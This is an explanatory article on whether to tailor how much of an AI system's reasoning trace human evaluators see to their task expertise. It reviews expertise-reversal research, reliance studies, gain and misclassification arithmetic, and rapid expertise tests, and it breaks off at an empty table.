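# Tailoring how much AI reasoning an evaluator sees to the evaluator's expertise

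## What it means to tailor displayed AI reasoning to the evaluator

Many AI systems write out intermediate steps before answering, and the people who check the answers often see some or all of those steps. Tailoring the display means choosing how much of this reasoning to show each person based on how much they already know about the task. The idea comes mostly from teaching, where instructors give beginners fully solved problems and then remove steps as they improve.

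Suppose someone asks an AI system how much 1,000 euros will grow to in two years at 5 percent compound interest, and the system answers 1,102.50 euros. A person new to compound interest may well expect 1,100, since 5 percent of 1,000 is 50 and two years make 100. The answer alone doesn't show where the extra 2.50 comes from. A tailored display would show this person every step. The balance after one year is 1,050. The first year's interest now earns interest too, so the second year's interest is 5 percent of 1,050, or 52.50, which brings the total to 1,102.50. An accountant would recognize the calculation as 1,000 × 1.05², so a tailored display would show them just the answer, perhaps with that expression beside it.

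### Evaluators, traces and the two ways to be wrong

Both people in the example are evaluators, people who judge whether an AI system's answer is right or acceptable. The reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps the model writes before its answer. The display level is how much of the trace the evaluator sees, from none (the answer alone) to every step. A display is tailored when its level is based on an estimate of the individual evaluator's expertise.

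A trace may not be a record of how the model got to its answer, though the word suggests one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that traces do not faithfully represent the model's computation. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the raw text. The novice who reads the four steps about compound interest sees an argument for 1,102.50, but the model may not have reached the figure that way.

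An evaluator can go wrong in two directions. If the system had answered 1,100 and the novice had accepted it, that would be overreliance: accepting an AI answer that is wrong. If the novice rejects 1,102.50, that is underreliance: rejecting an AI answer that is right. Researchers need to count the two separately, because an explanation can reduce one and increase the other. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, saw this happen. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student met a set of guidelines, with help from a model that was right 80 percent of the time. When the model's verdict came with a written reason, the tutors went wrong on 75.0 percent of the items the model had got wrong, up from 66.0 percent with the verdict alone. On the items the model had got right, their errors fell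 from 20.6 to 15.6 percent. The Prolific group moved the same way, by less. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. (Some of the overreliance is plain difficulty: with no verdict on the screen at all, the tutors still erred on 51.6 percent of the items that the model got wrong.)

### Why guidance can burden people who know the material

The case for showing an expert less of an AI's reasoning rests on a theory about working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using and can handle only a few new items at once. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. Part of it, called intrinsic load, comes from the difficulty of the material itself. The rest, called extraneous load, comes from dealing with a poor layout, searching for a method, or reading the same thing twice.

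Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains how knowledge reduces this load. People store what they have learned in long-term memory as organised structures, called schemas, and each schema takes up only one item's worth of working memory, however many parts it has. "Compound interest over two years" is one item for the accountant and five or six for the novice. A novice without a schema has to search for a solution by trial and error, which can fill working memory and leave little room for learning. A worked example, meaning a problem shown with every step of its solution, removes the need to search because, in Kalyuga's terms, its guidance stands in for the knowledge the novice lacks.

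An expert reading the same worked example already has a procedure for the problem and has to match it to the one on the page, which adds extraneous load. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) gives the same account of why solved examples help novices but add effort for experts.

Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a study in which he, Oksa and Chandler gave some readers extracts from Shakespeare's plays with a modern translation and notes worked into every line, and gave others only the original text. Novices learned better with the notes. Readers who knew Shakespeare well learned better without them, and those who had the notes reported a higher mental load. They could not help checking the notes against their own reading, which distracted them from the text.

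### The expertise reversal effect and its size

Psychologists call this pattern the expertise reversal effect: guidance that helps novices learn can hinder people who know more. The name is slightly misleading, because only the ranking of the methods reverses. As Kalyuga points out, experts usually still score higher than novices under every method.

The broadest evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod in the journal *Learning and Instruction*. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an account for teachers, reports that the team found 60 relevant studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, d = 0.505. Learners with much prior knowledge learned less with high support, d = −0.428. The measure d is a difference between averages in units of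 spread:

d = (mean score with high support − mean score with low support) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.505 means that the average novice with high support outscores about 69 percent of novices with low support. But among knowledgeable learners, the average one with low support outscores about 67 percent of those with high support. Both effects are medium-sized by the usual convention, and high support harms knowledgeable learners nearly as much as it helps novices. According to Learning and the Brain, the effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and there were few studies of primary schools.

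Results vary considerably around an average of this kind. *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes an experiment on coordinate geometry in which worked examples clearly beat practice for students who knew little, while students who knew more did equally well with either. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites research with the opposite pattern, in which worked examples on mathematical argument worked best for students with higher prior knowledge, possibly because those students could tell relevant information from irrelevant. Kalyuga acknowledges that the effect often does not reverse fully, especially where the gap between novices and experts is narrow. Designers should therefore expect long explanations to help experts less than novices. Such explanations may even harm experts, but designers should not assume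 this for a new task.

### Expertise here means a narrow class of tasks

"Expertise" in these studies means skill at a particular kind of task, not a profession or a title. Kalyuga defines task-specific expertise as the ability to perform fluently in a specific class of tasks, and says that people who have it typically go quickly to an advanced stage of the solution, skipping some or all of the steps between. By this definition, a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. The accountant is an expert on the savings question but may be a novice on the next one if it asks how two medicines interact.

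In the praise experiment, tutors working without AI help judged 69.6 percent of the items correctly and Prolific participants judged 71.4 percent correctly, a difference well within chance. Apparently, either training as a tutor had not made the tutors better at this task, or the short lesson on effective praise that Chen and colleagues gave everyone beforehand had closed the gap. In both cases, a system that set the display level by job title would have given the two groups different displays without good reason.

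No fixed point separates novices from experts. Most of the teaching studies split their participants into low and high groups for convenience, but knowledge and support both vary continuously. That is why Learning and the Brain warns teachers against reading the meta-analysis as a set of step-by-step rules. A display designer has the same problem, but must still give the machine an explicit rule for how much reasoning to show.

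### Learning from a solution and judging an answer

All the evidence on expertise reversal so far concerns learning. In the typical experiment, students take a pre-test, study under one method or another, and then take a post-test on their own to measure how much they retained. An evaluator instead has to accept or reject an answer while the display is still on the screen, and doesn't need to be able to solve a similar problem later.

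The classroom findings are hard to carry over to AI answers mainly because a teacher's worked example is normally correct, while a reasoning trace may contain a mistake. Swapping one test score for another will not fix this. A student benefits from absorbing a correct example as easily as possible, but an evaluator who accepts a mistaken step without question has failed at the task. Lower cognitive load could help a novice notice the mistake by freeing up attention, but it could also make the wrong argument easier to accept. We cannot tell from cognitive load theory alone which of these will happen.

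For experts, the analogy is weak in another way. The Shakespeare readers wasted effort comparing the notes with their own interpretation, but an evaluator's job is to make that kind of comparison. It is how an accountant would catch a trace that applied the second year's 5 percent to the wrong balance. Load is extraneous only relative to a goal, and the evaluator's goal differs from the readers'. Some of the comparison is still wasted effort, since an accountant gains nothing from confirming that 5 percent of 1,000 is 50. But a display that omits steps to spare experts this effort might also omit the step that was wrong.

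A missing step also affects learners and evaluators differently. A learner has to supply the step a teacher leaves out and may learn something from trying, even if the attempt fails, whereas an evaluator who cannot supply it has to guess.

A few experiments measure judgment directly, and the most relevant is by Palod and colleagues. They gave high-school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers, another 25 also saw the full reasoning trace, and three more groups saw other kinds of explanation. Before each problem, participants rated how well they knew it. The table gives the share of judgments that were correct.

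| Participant's own rating of the problem | Answer alone | Answer and full trace |
|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% |

That looks like expertise reversal in judgment, and it is the best reason to take the proposal seriously, but the result is fragile. Each condition produced only about 200 judgments, and the researchers had picked participants who would mostly be unable to solve the problems, so the top row rests on few cases. The ratings were the participants' own. People who claimed to know an answer also had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have made them better judges. Knowledgeable participants scored 79.2 percent with a summary of the trace, almost exactly the same as with the answer alone, so the problem may be the length or form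 of a raw trace rather than seeing reasoning as such.

In the same study, participants accepted 75.0 percent of right answers with the full trace and 60.4 percent without it. They accepted about the same share of wrong answers either way (54.0 percent with the trace and 54.2 percent without), so on these numbers the trace made people neither better nor worse at catching errors. These results are milder than the abstract, where Palod and colleagues write that traces increase acceptance of AI answers regardless of correctness.

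People can prefer an easier-to-read display of AI reasoning, and feel more capable with it, without judging the AI's answers more accurately. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to reduce extraneous cognitive load by breaking reasoning traces into self-contained steps. Each step included its goal, premises and partial result, with links to the earlier steps it depended on. Eighty online participants checked AI solutions to school-level word problems, some using this format and others using ordinary running text. Those with the structured format rated it easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). They judged 62 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 68 percent for those with ordinary text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schröppel suspects that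 the structured format didn't improve accuracy because its traces were about three times as long, measured in tokens. He did not measure cognitive load, so the study cannot show whether the format reduced it.

### Several lines of work, no standard version

No single paper defines the tailored display in the savings example. The proposal draws on several lines of work that differ in what they adapt and who decides. Most of that work had a purpose other than helping people catch wrong answers.

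Interviews show that some users want this tailoring. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who use AI at work, six of them doctors. Experienced users of medical AI wanted compressed signals that they could check quickly against their own judgment, while less experienced users wanted fuller rationales to learn from. One radiologist complained that the systems treat everybody alike: "Right now, it's all the same." These preferences are useful to know but limited as evidence, since Schröppel's participants also got something they preferred. Trainees also raise the learning problem again, because a trainee who checks AI answers is trying to learn and to judge at the same time, and the best display for learning may not be the best for judging.

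Other researchers adapt the text the system writes. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes an assistant instructed to give novices detailed step-by-step directions and experts succinct, more technical answers. *ExPerT* (2026) estimates a person's expertise from their typing behaviour and the wording of their question, then adjusts the explanation to match. Both systems change the explanation itself, rather than how much the reader sees of a trace the model has already written.

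*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends both adapting to the user's expertise and progressive disclosure, in which the user starts with a short version and opens further layers. Progressive disclosure alone doesn't require estimating what the user knows, but it relies on users to notice when they need more. A novice who is sure the answer should be 1,100 might never open the second layer.

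*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) makes the most explicit link to teaching. It cites the expertise reversal effect and suggests that an AI coding tool should demand less elaborate explanations from programmers as they become more competent. In this case, the learner writes the explanation and the tool assesses it, with the aim of building skill. The paper leaves this gradual reduction to future work.

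These approaches mostly agree that novices should get more steps in plainer words, but they agree much less about experts. *ExPerT* gives experts explanations built on formal theory, which need not be short. The radiologist in the interviews wanted information beyond the answer itself, such as a warning that the thickness of the scan slices might limit the system's performance. So one system might give the accountant a single expression, another might explain exponential growth, and a third might give the answer with a note that it ignores tax.

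## When different evaluators need different displays

Tailoring can raise accuracy only when different groups of evaluators do best with different displays. It is not enough for one group to benefit more than another from the same display. Suppose that full reasoning raises novices' accuracy by eight points and experts' accuracy by two. Everyone should still see the full reasoning, because experts who saw less would lose two points.

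### How much tailoring can gain

The most that tailoring can add is the average over groups of each group's best accuracy, minus the best accuracy that one display gives everyone. Let p(g) be the share of evaluators who belong to group g, and A(g, d) that group's accuracy with display d. Then

gain = Σ_g p(g) × max_d A(g, d) − max_d Σ_g p(g) × A(g, d)

where Σ_g adds up over the groups and max_d picks the display with the highest value. The gain is never negative. It is zero whenever a single display is at least as good as the others for every group.

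In the following invented example, half of the evaluators are novices and half are experts, and the system can show either its full reasoning or a short version.

| | Full reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70% | 62% |
| Experts | 80% | 84% |
| Average if everyone sees the same display | 75% | 73% |

With perfect tailoring, novices see the full reasoning and experts see the short version, for an average of (70 + 84) ÷ 2 = 77 percent. The best single display gives 75 percent, so tailoring adds two percentage points.

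A novice loses eight points with the wrong display and an expert loses four, but tailoring raises the pool's average by only two. The best uniform display is already the one novices need, so only the experts gain, and they are half of the pool. When two groups need opposite displays, multiplying each group's share of the pool by the points it loses with the wrong display gives two products, and the smaller one is the average gain. Here the products are 4 and 2. If novices made up 80 percent of the pool, the experts' product would be 0.2 × 4, and the gain would shrink to 0.8 points.

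### What it costs to misjudge someone's expertise

The 77 percent assumes that the system always knows who is an expert. Suppose instead that it misclassifies a share m of each group. A novice whom it takes for an expert sees the short version and loses eight points, and an expert whom it takes for a novice loses four. The average loss is six points, so

accuracy with tailoring = 77 − 6m

If the system misclassifies one person in ten, accuracy is 76.4 percent, and almost a third of the gain is lost. At m = 1/3, accuracy is 75 percent, the same as showing everyone the full reasoning, so a test of expertise that is right two times out of three would be useless in this example. Choosing each person's display by coin toss would give 74 percent.

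Mistaking a novice for an expert lowers accuracy twice as much as mistaking an expert for a novice. If the system misclassifies a share m₁ of the novices and a share m₂ of the experts, accuracy is 77 − 4m₁ − 2m₂. Mistaking half of the novices for experts cancels the gain even if the system recognizes every expert. If the system instead treats everyone as a novice, they all see the full reasoning, and accuracy is no worse than with the uniform display. The system should therefore lean towards showing more when it is unsure about someone. With these numbers, it should choose the short version only if the person is more than two-thirds likely to be an expert.

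All of this depends on the four accuracies in the table. A real designer would have to measure them on people judging AI answers.

### When both groups gain from the same display

Education researchers faced a similar problem with learning styles, the idea that students learn more when teaching suits their preferred way of taking in information. *Learning Styles*, a review of the evidence, set a strict standard for testing this claim. Researchers must divide students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The results support the claim only if the method that works best for one style differs from the method that works best for another.

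In statistics, an interaction means that the effect of a treatment depends on who receives it. In a crossover interaction, the best treatment differs between groups, and the gain formula is positive only in this case. The 2025 meta-analysis of teaching studies found a crossover interaction, but the outcome was learning.

When a display seems to help one group of evaluators more than another, the result can look like a case for tailoring. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 222 physicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Some of the X-rays carried a mark showing where the condition was visible. The marks improved the performance of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66 percent (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.41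 percent (p = 0.120). Researchers usually call a result significant when p, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the marks had no effect, is below 0.05.

Both groups did better with the marks, though only the non-radiologists improved significantly. On one hard case, the marks seem to have helped the radiologists a good deal. A hospital that followed these results would show the marks to everyone. A more important limit for evaluators is that all the advice in the experiment was correct, so the results can't show whether the marks would also have made doctors more willing to accept a wrong diagnosis.

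### Reliance can change while accuracy stays put

Many studies that report a difference between novices and experts measured how often people followed the AI, not how accurate their judgments were. Someone who follows the AI more often will catch fewer of its mistakes but also reject fewer of its right answers, so the effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right.

For a task with two possible answers, let q be the share of items that the AI gets right, u the rate of underreliance on those items, and o the rate of overreliance on the rest. Then

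accuracy = q × (1 − u) + (1 − q) × (1 − o)

In the tutoring experiment by Chen and colleagues, written reasons raised the tutors' overreliance by 9.0 points and cut their underreliance by 5.0 (p = 0.004 for each, across all 95 participants). These effects nearly cancelled because the AI was right on 80 percent of the items, which makes the expected change in accuracy 0.8 × 5.0 − 0.2 × 9.0, a gain of about two points. The measured effect of written reasons on accuracy was not significant.

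With a less accurate AI, the same shifts in reliance would have done harm. Written reasons would lower the tutors' accuracy if the AI were right less than about 64 percent of the time, and the Prolific participants' accuracy if it were right less than about 69 percent of the time. Between those figures, tutors would do better with reasons and the Prolific participants would do better without them, which is the reversal that tailoring requires. This range is too narrow to build on, particularly since it comes from small differences between noisy averages. But it does mean that a crossover found with one AI system may disappear with the next, even with the same evaluators.

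There was no crossover at the AI's actual accuracy. Each participant judged 20 items with each of five displays, and the table shows the share of judgments each group got right.

| Display | Tutors | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Verdict and written reason | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Verdict and highlighted text | 70.7% | 76.2% |
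| Verdict, highlighted text and written reason | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Both columns are highest in the last row, so the gain formula gives zero. Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend adapting explanations to expertise, because the two groups relied on the AI differently. With the verdict alone, tutors followed wrong verdicts less often than the Prolific group (66.0 against 75.5 percent) and rejected right ones more often (20.6 against 13.4 percent). Tutors were more sceptical, and because the AI was usually right, their scepticism caused more errors than it prevented. A better display for tutors would have to make them more selective about which verdicts they reject, and none of the five clearly did.

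Time is a better argument for a short display in this experiment, but it applies to both groups. Adding the written reason to the verdict raised the average time per item from 5.9 to 10.3 seconds for tutors and from 6.9 to 11.9 seconds for the Prolific group. An employer who wanted to save that time might reasonably drop the reasons for everyone.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes a similar result for tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and seemed to offer no benefit over showing the AI's confidence.

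Designers who want evidence that explanations affect novices and experts differently can often use an older experiment, from before chatbots wrote out their reasoning. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019) had 529 people play a restaurant game. In each round, players chose a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill with two simulated diners. An assistant recommended a dish, and some players also saw a bar chart of the points it predicted for each choice, which were the basis for its advice.

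Only the quarter of players who said they knew least about such games followed the advice more often when they saw the chart. They followed it in about 40 percent of rounds with the chart and about 30 percent without it. Following the advice more often probably helped them, since players chose the best dish in 59 percent of rounds, while even the most error-prone version of the assistant recommended it in 60 percent. Schaffer and colleagues found this difference in reliance, but they did not test whether the chart's effect on the quality of choices also differed between novices and experts.

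Schaffer and colleagues did find that the chart left the players who claimed the most familiarity with the game less aware of what was going on in it. But these players were overconfident. Players who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower on a test of the rules, and when the researchers used test scores instead of claims, they reported no such effect. A system that shortened its reasoning for players who claimed the most familiarity would have withheld it from some of the weaker players.

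### Evidence that more explanation can hurt

The largest experiment on displayed reasoning varied what people knew about a case, not their skill. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to act as hiring managers. They predicted whether each candidate, rated on education and experience, would be hired, first alone and then after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw no reasoning, a second saw one line of argument, and a third saw three that led to the same recommendation.

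After 20 candidates, participants also got a rating for personality fit, which mattered more to the outcome than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Everyone therefore had good reason to overrule the AI more often, and everyone did, but those who could read its reasoning overruled it less often than those who could not. In this second half, final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3 percent of the time with no reasoning, 81.3 percent with brief reasoning and 81.7 percent with extensive reasoning.

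As a result, the extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, but by only 16.2 points for those who saw the brief version and 15.0 points for those who saw the extensive version. Both differences from the no-reasoning group were significant. This comparison directly measures an interaction, meaning how the effect of the display depends on what the evaluator knows, but it doesn't show whether the effect changed sign. If extensive reasoning raised accuracy by x points in the first half, it changed accuracy by x − 3.2 points in the second, which is a loss only if x was below 3.2. Chen, Gao and Liang describe the benefit in the first half as modest, so a change of sign is plausible.

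This is fairly good evidence that displayed reasoning can distract people from things they know that the AI doesn't. It is weaker evidence for shortening the reasoning, since the brief version raised agreement about as much as the extensive one. The participants also weren't experts at hiring. The researchers suggest that real experts might resist the effect because they trust their own knowledge, or might be more susceptible to it if the AI used the jargon of their field.

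The clearest crossover by skill comes from *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), in which 30 people built a house in the video game Minecraft with a computer-controlled teammate that fetched and prepared materials. Each player worked with three versions of the teammate. One gave no explanation, one showed a short phrase about what it was doing, and one showed the whole decision tree it used to choose its actions. Players had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

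Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but explanations slowed experts down. The best display was therefore the phrase for novices and no explanation for experts, which meets the condition for tailoring. Experts were also slower when the teammate showed more about its decisions, including its guess at what the experts were doing.

But the novices did not benefit from the fullest display, the decision tree. They built faster with the phrase, which fits poorly with the proposal to give beginners every step. The study also measured building time, and no player had to accept or reject an answer. Reading takes time away from building even when the explanation is good, whereas an evaluator who spends that time reading may catch a mistake.

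Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, ran a related test in the cooking game Overcooked, with a teammate trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). In some groups, the teammate announced its next task, such as fetching an onion, in text or speech. The 24 players who got announcements scored 114.2 points on average, and the 14 who didn't scored 125.0. Nearly all the players were experienced gamers, so the direction agrees with the Minecraft result for experts, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Players with announcements seemed to improve faster, by 9.3 points a session against 4.6, but this wasn't significant either (p = 0.087). If that trend is real, four sessions of 80 seconds may have been too few to show how much explanations help experienced players.

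De Vries, Franke and Schrills (2025), in *Can Less Be More?*, studied a medical task much closer to judging AI answers. They compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on forearm fractures in children, using two systems. One recommended a diagnosis and a treatment and gave explanations to support them. The other made no recommendation and gave feedback on whatever the user proposed. The researchers deliberately made some of the systems' outputs wrong to see whether people noticed.

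On the wrong cases, the average difference between the two systems was 0.70 for students and −0.27 for physicians. Opposite signs would mean that each group did better with a different system, but with only 21 people, the contrast between groups was well within chance (p = 0.211). It is also unclear which system each group did better with, because de Vries and colleagues write in their discussion that students did worse without a recommendation, but the signs as defined in a note under their results imply the opposite. The two systems also differed in who had to come up with the diagnosis, so the study provides little evidence about how many steps of reasoning to show.

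### Who tested the interaction

An effect that is significant in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. The radiologists' 3.41 percent and the other physicians' 5.66 percent could easily come from the same underlying benefit. Researchers have to test the difference between the two effects to find out, and most of these studies did not do that for accuracy.

| Study | What separated the groups | Test of whether the display's effect depended on the group |
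|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (tutoring) | Trained tutor or not | Only for AI help against no help: p = 0.341 |
| Chen, Gao and Liang (hiring) | Extra information or not | Yes, for accuracy: p = 0.042 (brief) and 0.002 (extensive) |
| De Vries and colleagues | Physician or student | Yes, for accuracy: p = 0.700 (all cases) and 0.211 (wrong cases) |
| Fernandes and Sardinha | No novice group | Not possible |
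| Schaffer and colleagues | Claimed familiarity; test score | For awareness of the game, not for accuracy |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologist or not | No |
| Paleja and colleagues | Speed when building alone | Tested each group separately, for building time |

Putting sample averages straight into the gain formula is also risky. If two displays are equally good for both groups, chance alone will make different displays score higher in the two groups about half the time. The formula will then give a gain that doesn't exist, and this false gain is likely to be larger in smaller studies.

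Of these seven studies, only the one on fractures tested whether professional expertise changed a display's effect on accuracy, and it was far too small to settle the question. For reasoning traces, the closest result to a crossover is still the fragile one from Palod and colleagues for people who said they knew the answer. Trials of adaptive displays can measure the gain from tailoring more directly, but they also need a good uniform display for comparison. A designer who tailors without such evidence accepts the harm of misclassifying people in return for a gain that may be zero.

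## How to measure an evaluator's expertise quickly

Tailoring the display requires an estimate of the evaluator's expertise in the kind of task on the screen. A two-hour exam would provide a good estimate, but it is too long for someone who only needs to check a savings calculation. In *Assessment of Task-Specific Expertise*, Kalyuga (2009) requires a usable test to be fast enough to run while someone works and still distinguish levels of skill. He modelled his approach on classic chess studies in which players saw a realistic position briefly, then rebuilt it from memory. Strong players do this well because they recognize familiar groups of pieces. A rapid expertise assessment similarly shows someone a problem briefly and records their immediate interpretation of it.

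### Two rapid tests on one equation

A beginner solving 3(x + 2) = 21 might write 3x + 6 = 21, then 3x = 15, then x = 5. Someone who has solved hundreds of these equations may write x = 5 at once.

Kalyuga and his colleague John Sweller built the first-step method on this difference. The learner sees the equation for a limited time and writes only the next line of the solution. The further along that line is, the higher the score. A simple version of the scoring looks like this:

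| First line the learner writes | Steps skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a wrong line such as 3x + 2 = 21 | n/a | 0 |
| 3x + 6 = 21 | None | 1 |
| 3x = 15 | One | 2 |
| x = 5 | Two | 3 |

A conventional test that marks only the final answer would give full marks to anyone who got to x = 5, however slowly. The time limit matters too, because with a minute to spare, a beginner could try values of x until one fitted and answer x = 5 without knowing any algebra.

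The table doesn't cover a learner who divides both sides by 3 and writes x + 2 = 7, which is correct and arguably neater than multiplying out the bracket. For tasks with several routes to the solution, Kalyuga suggests the rapid verification method. The learner sees possible steps one at a time and quickly clicks "right" or "wrong" for each. For this equation, the steps might be 3x + 6 = 21 (right), 3x + 2 = 21 (wrong), x + 2 = 7 (right), 3x = 27 (wrong) and x = 5 (right). A computer can score the clicks immediately.

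Both methods agree fairly well with longer tests. Kalyuga reports correlations of up to 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement) between first-step scores and conventional tests in algebra, coordinate geometry and word problems. The fastest of the rapid tests took about a fifth of the usual time. To check the verification method, Kalyuga (2006), in *Validating a Rapid Verification Method for Cognitive Diagnosis*, filmed 33 university students thinking aloud as they solved problems, and scored the steps they took. Verification scores correlated with these observations at 0.71 for problems about combined motion, such as a swimmer crossing a moving wave, and at 0.75 for problems about transforming graphs. On the motion problems, students needed about three seconds per step. The method has also worked on a test of reading comprehension.

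A correlation of 0.71 sounds high, but it sorts people rather roughly. Suppose that both sets of scores follow bell curves, and that the system calls everyone above the median an expert and everyone below it a novice. Two tests with correlation r then agree on this share of people:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The share of people classified correctly is 87 percent for r = 0.92 and 75 percent for r = 0.71. In the invented example of novices and experts, tailoring breaks even when one person in three is misclassified, so misclassifying one in four would leave only a quarter of the gain from tailoring. With so few students, the true correlation for the motion problems could be as low as 0.48, the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that value, the test misclassifies 34 percent of people and tailoring gains nothing.

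### Adding effort to the score

Two learners may both write x = 5, one of them with ease and the other with a struggle. Researchers capture the difference by asking people to rate their mental effort or the difficulty of the task, and combining the rating with the test score. The usual definition of efficiency is

efficiency = z(performance) − z(effort)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person lies above the group's average. Someone who performs one standard deviation above average, with effort half a standard deviation below it, has an efficiency of 1.5.

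This formula needs averages for a whole group, which a system may not have while someone is still working. For their algebra tutor, Kalyuga and Sweller therefore used a ratio:

efficiency = performance ÷ rated cognitive load

Efficiency is the score divided by the load rating, so a score of 3 gives an efficiency of 1.5 when the load rating is 2 and 0.5 when it is 6. Each class of tasks had a critical efficiency value, and a learner who reached it counted as proficient.

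The ratio can overrate evaluators who might approve a wrong step. A score of 1 with a load rating of 1 gives the same efficiency as a score of 5 with a rating of 5, so someone who gets little right but finds the task easy can look as proficient as someone who gets everything right with moderate effort.

Setting separate thresholds for verification scores and mental load avoids the problem. *Efficiency-based approach to tailoring instruction to levels of performance in adaptive e-learning* (Kalyuga, 2005) paired rapid verification with a rating of mental load. A tutor for motion problems that used such a pairing moved learners on only if they correctly judged every step before the final number and rated the difficulty below 5 on a nine-point scale. These learners did no better than those moved on by verification scores alone, so the rating had no detectable benefit in the experiment.

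### The 2005 algebra tutor and its yoked control

In 2005, Kalyuga and Sweller tested whether acting on these measurements helps. High-school students learned to solve linear equations with a computer tutor. The tutor used a first-step test and a difficulty rating to choose how much guidance each student got at the start. Students took another rapid test at the end of each stage. Those whose efficiency was high enough went on to a stage with fewer worked-out steps, and the rest repeated the stage.

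The comparison group was a yoked control. The researchers paired each control student with a student in the adaptive group and gave both the same sequence of instruction. If the adaptive student repeated the second stage, so did the control student, even one who had already mastered it. Both groups therefore studied the same material in the same amounts, and any difference between them came from how well the sequence fitted the student.

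The adaptive group gained more knowledge than the control group between the pre-test and the post-test (effect size 0.55) and more efficiency (0.69). If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.55 means that the average student in the adaptive group gained more than about 71 percent of the control group did. An earlier version of the tutor, which used the first-step test without the ratings, had an effect size of 0.46. Kalyuga's review gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these effects, so their precision is unclear.

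A yoked control is a good way to isolate the value of fit, but it exaggerates the practical gain from tailoring. Each control student gets a sequence meant for someone else, which may be worse than one sensible sequence for everyone. In the invented example, accuracy was 77 percent with perfect tailoring and 75 percent with the best uniform display. Yoked evaluators, who would see their partner's display regardless of their own expertise, would average 74 percent. A yoked experiment would therefore show a gain of three points where a designer could expect two. The algebra experiment also measured learning, so it supports using the rapid test to guide teaching but doesn't show whether the test can guide a display for judging answers.

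### Job titles and self-ratings

Even a short test takes time, so designers look for quicker signals, such as the person's job. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, the researchers asked experts on a customer-data product to estimate how much a typical person in each role knew about each area of the product. The assistant used these estimates to adapt its answers. As the paper acknowledges, two people with the same role and years of experience can know different things. The trained tutors who judged praise no better than untrained participants are an example.

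Asking people to rate their own expertise is almost as quick, but people with little skill tend to overrate themselves, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. In the restaurant game, the players who claimed the most familiarity tended to score lower on the rules. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) reports experiments on how such misjudgments affect the use of AI. People may rely on AI too much when they misjudge its competence, and too little when they misjudge their own.

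That second error is a problem for a tailored display because someone who overrates himself tends to reject a correct answer that contradicts his own. If the system relies on his self-rating, it will also hide the reasoning steps that might have changed his mind.

A designer could instead let people choose how much help they see. According to Kalyuga, studies of learner control have found that it harms learning more often than it helps, and he expects choice to work only for people who already know enough to choose well. But in an experiment by Salden and colleagues that Kalyuga reviews, learners who chose tasks by preference did about as well as those who were assigned tasks based on an efficiency score, and both groups did better than learners whose tasks weren't adapted at all.

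### Feeling expert and being expert

Self-ratings may still be worth collecting, because people who feel they are experts treat advice differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that abstain, or withhold advice, on some decisions. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, each with four or five options, two of them good. Participants first chose alone, then saw the AI's response and could switch.

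The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen middle decisions. The researchers had told this group in the instructions that the AI would give advice only when it judged its input beneficial. On the last two decisions, the AI advised both groups in the same way, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option it recommended.

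| Participants | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
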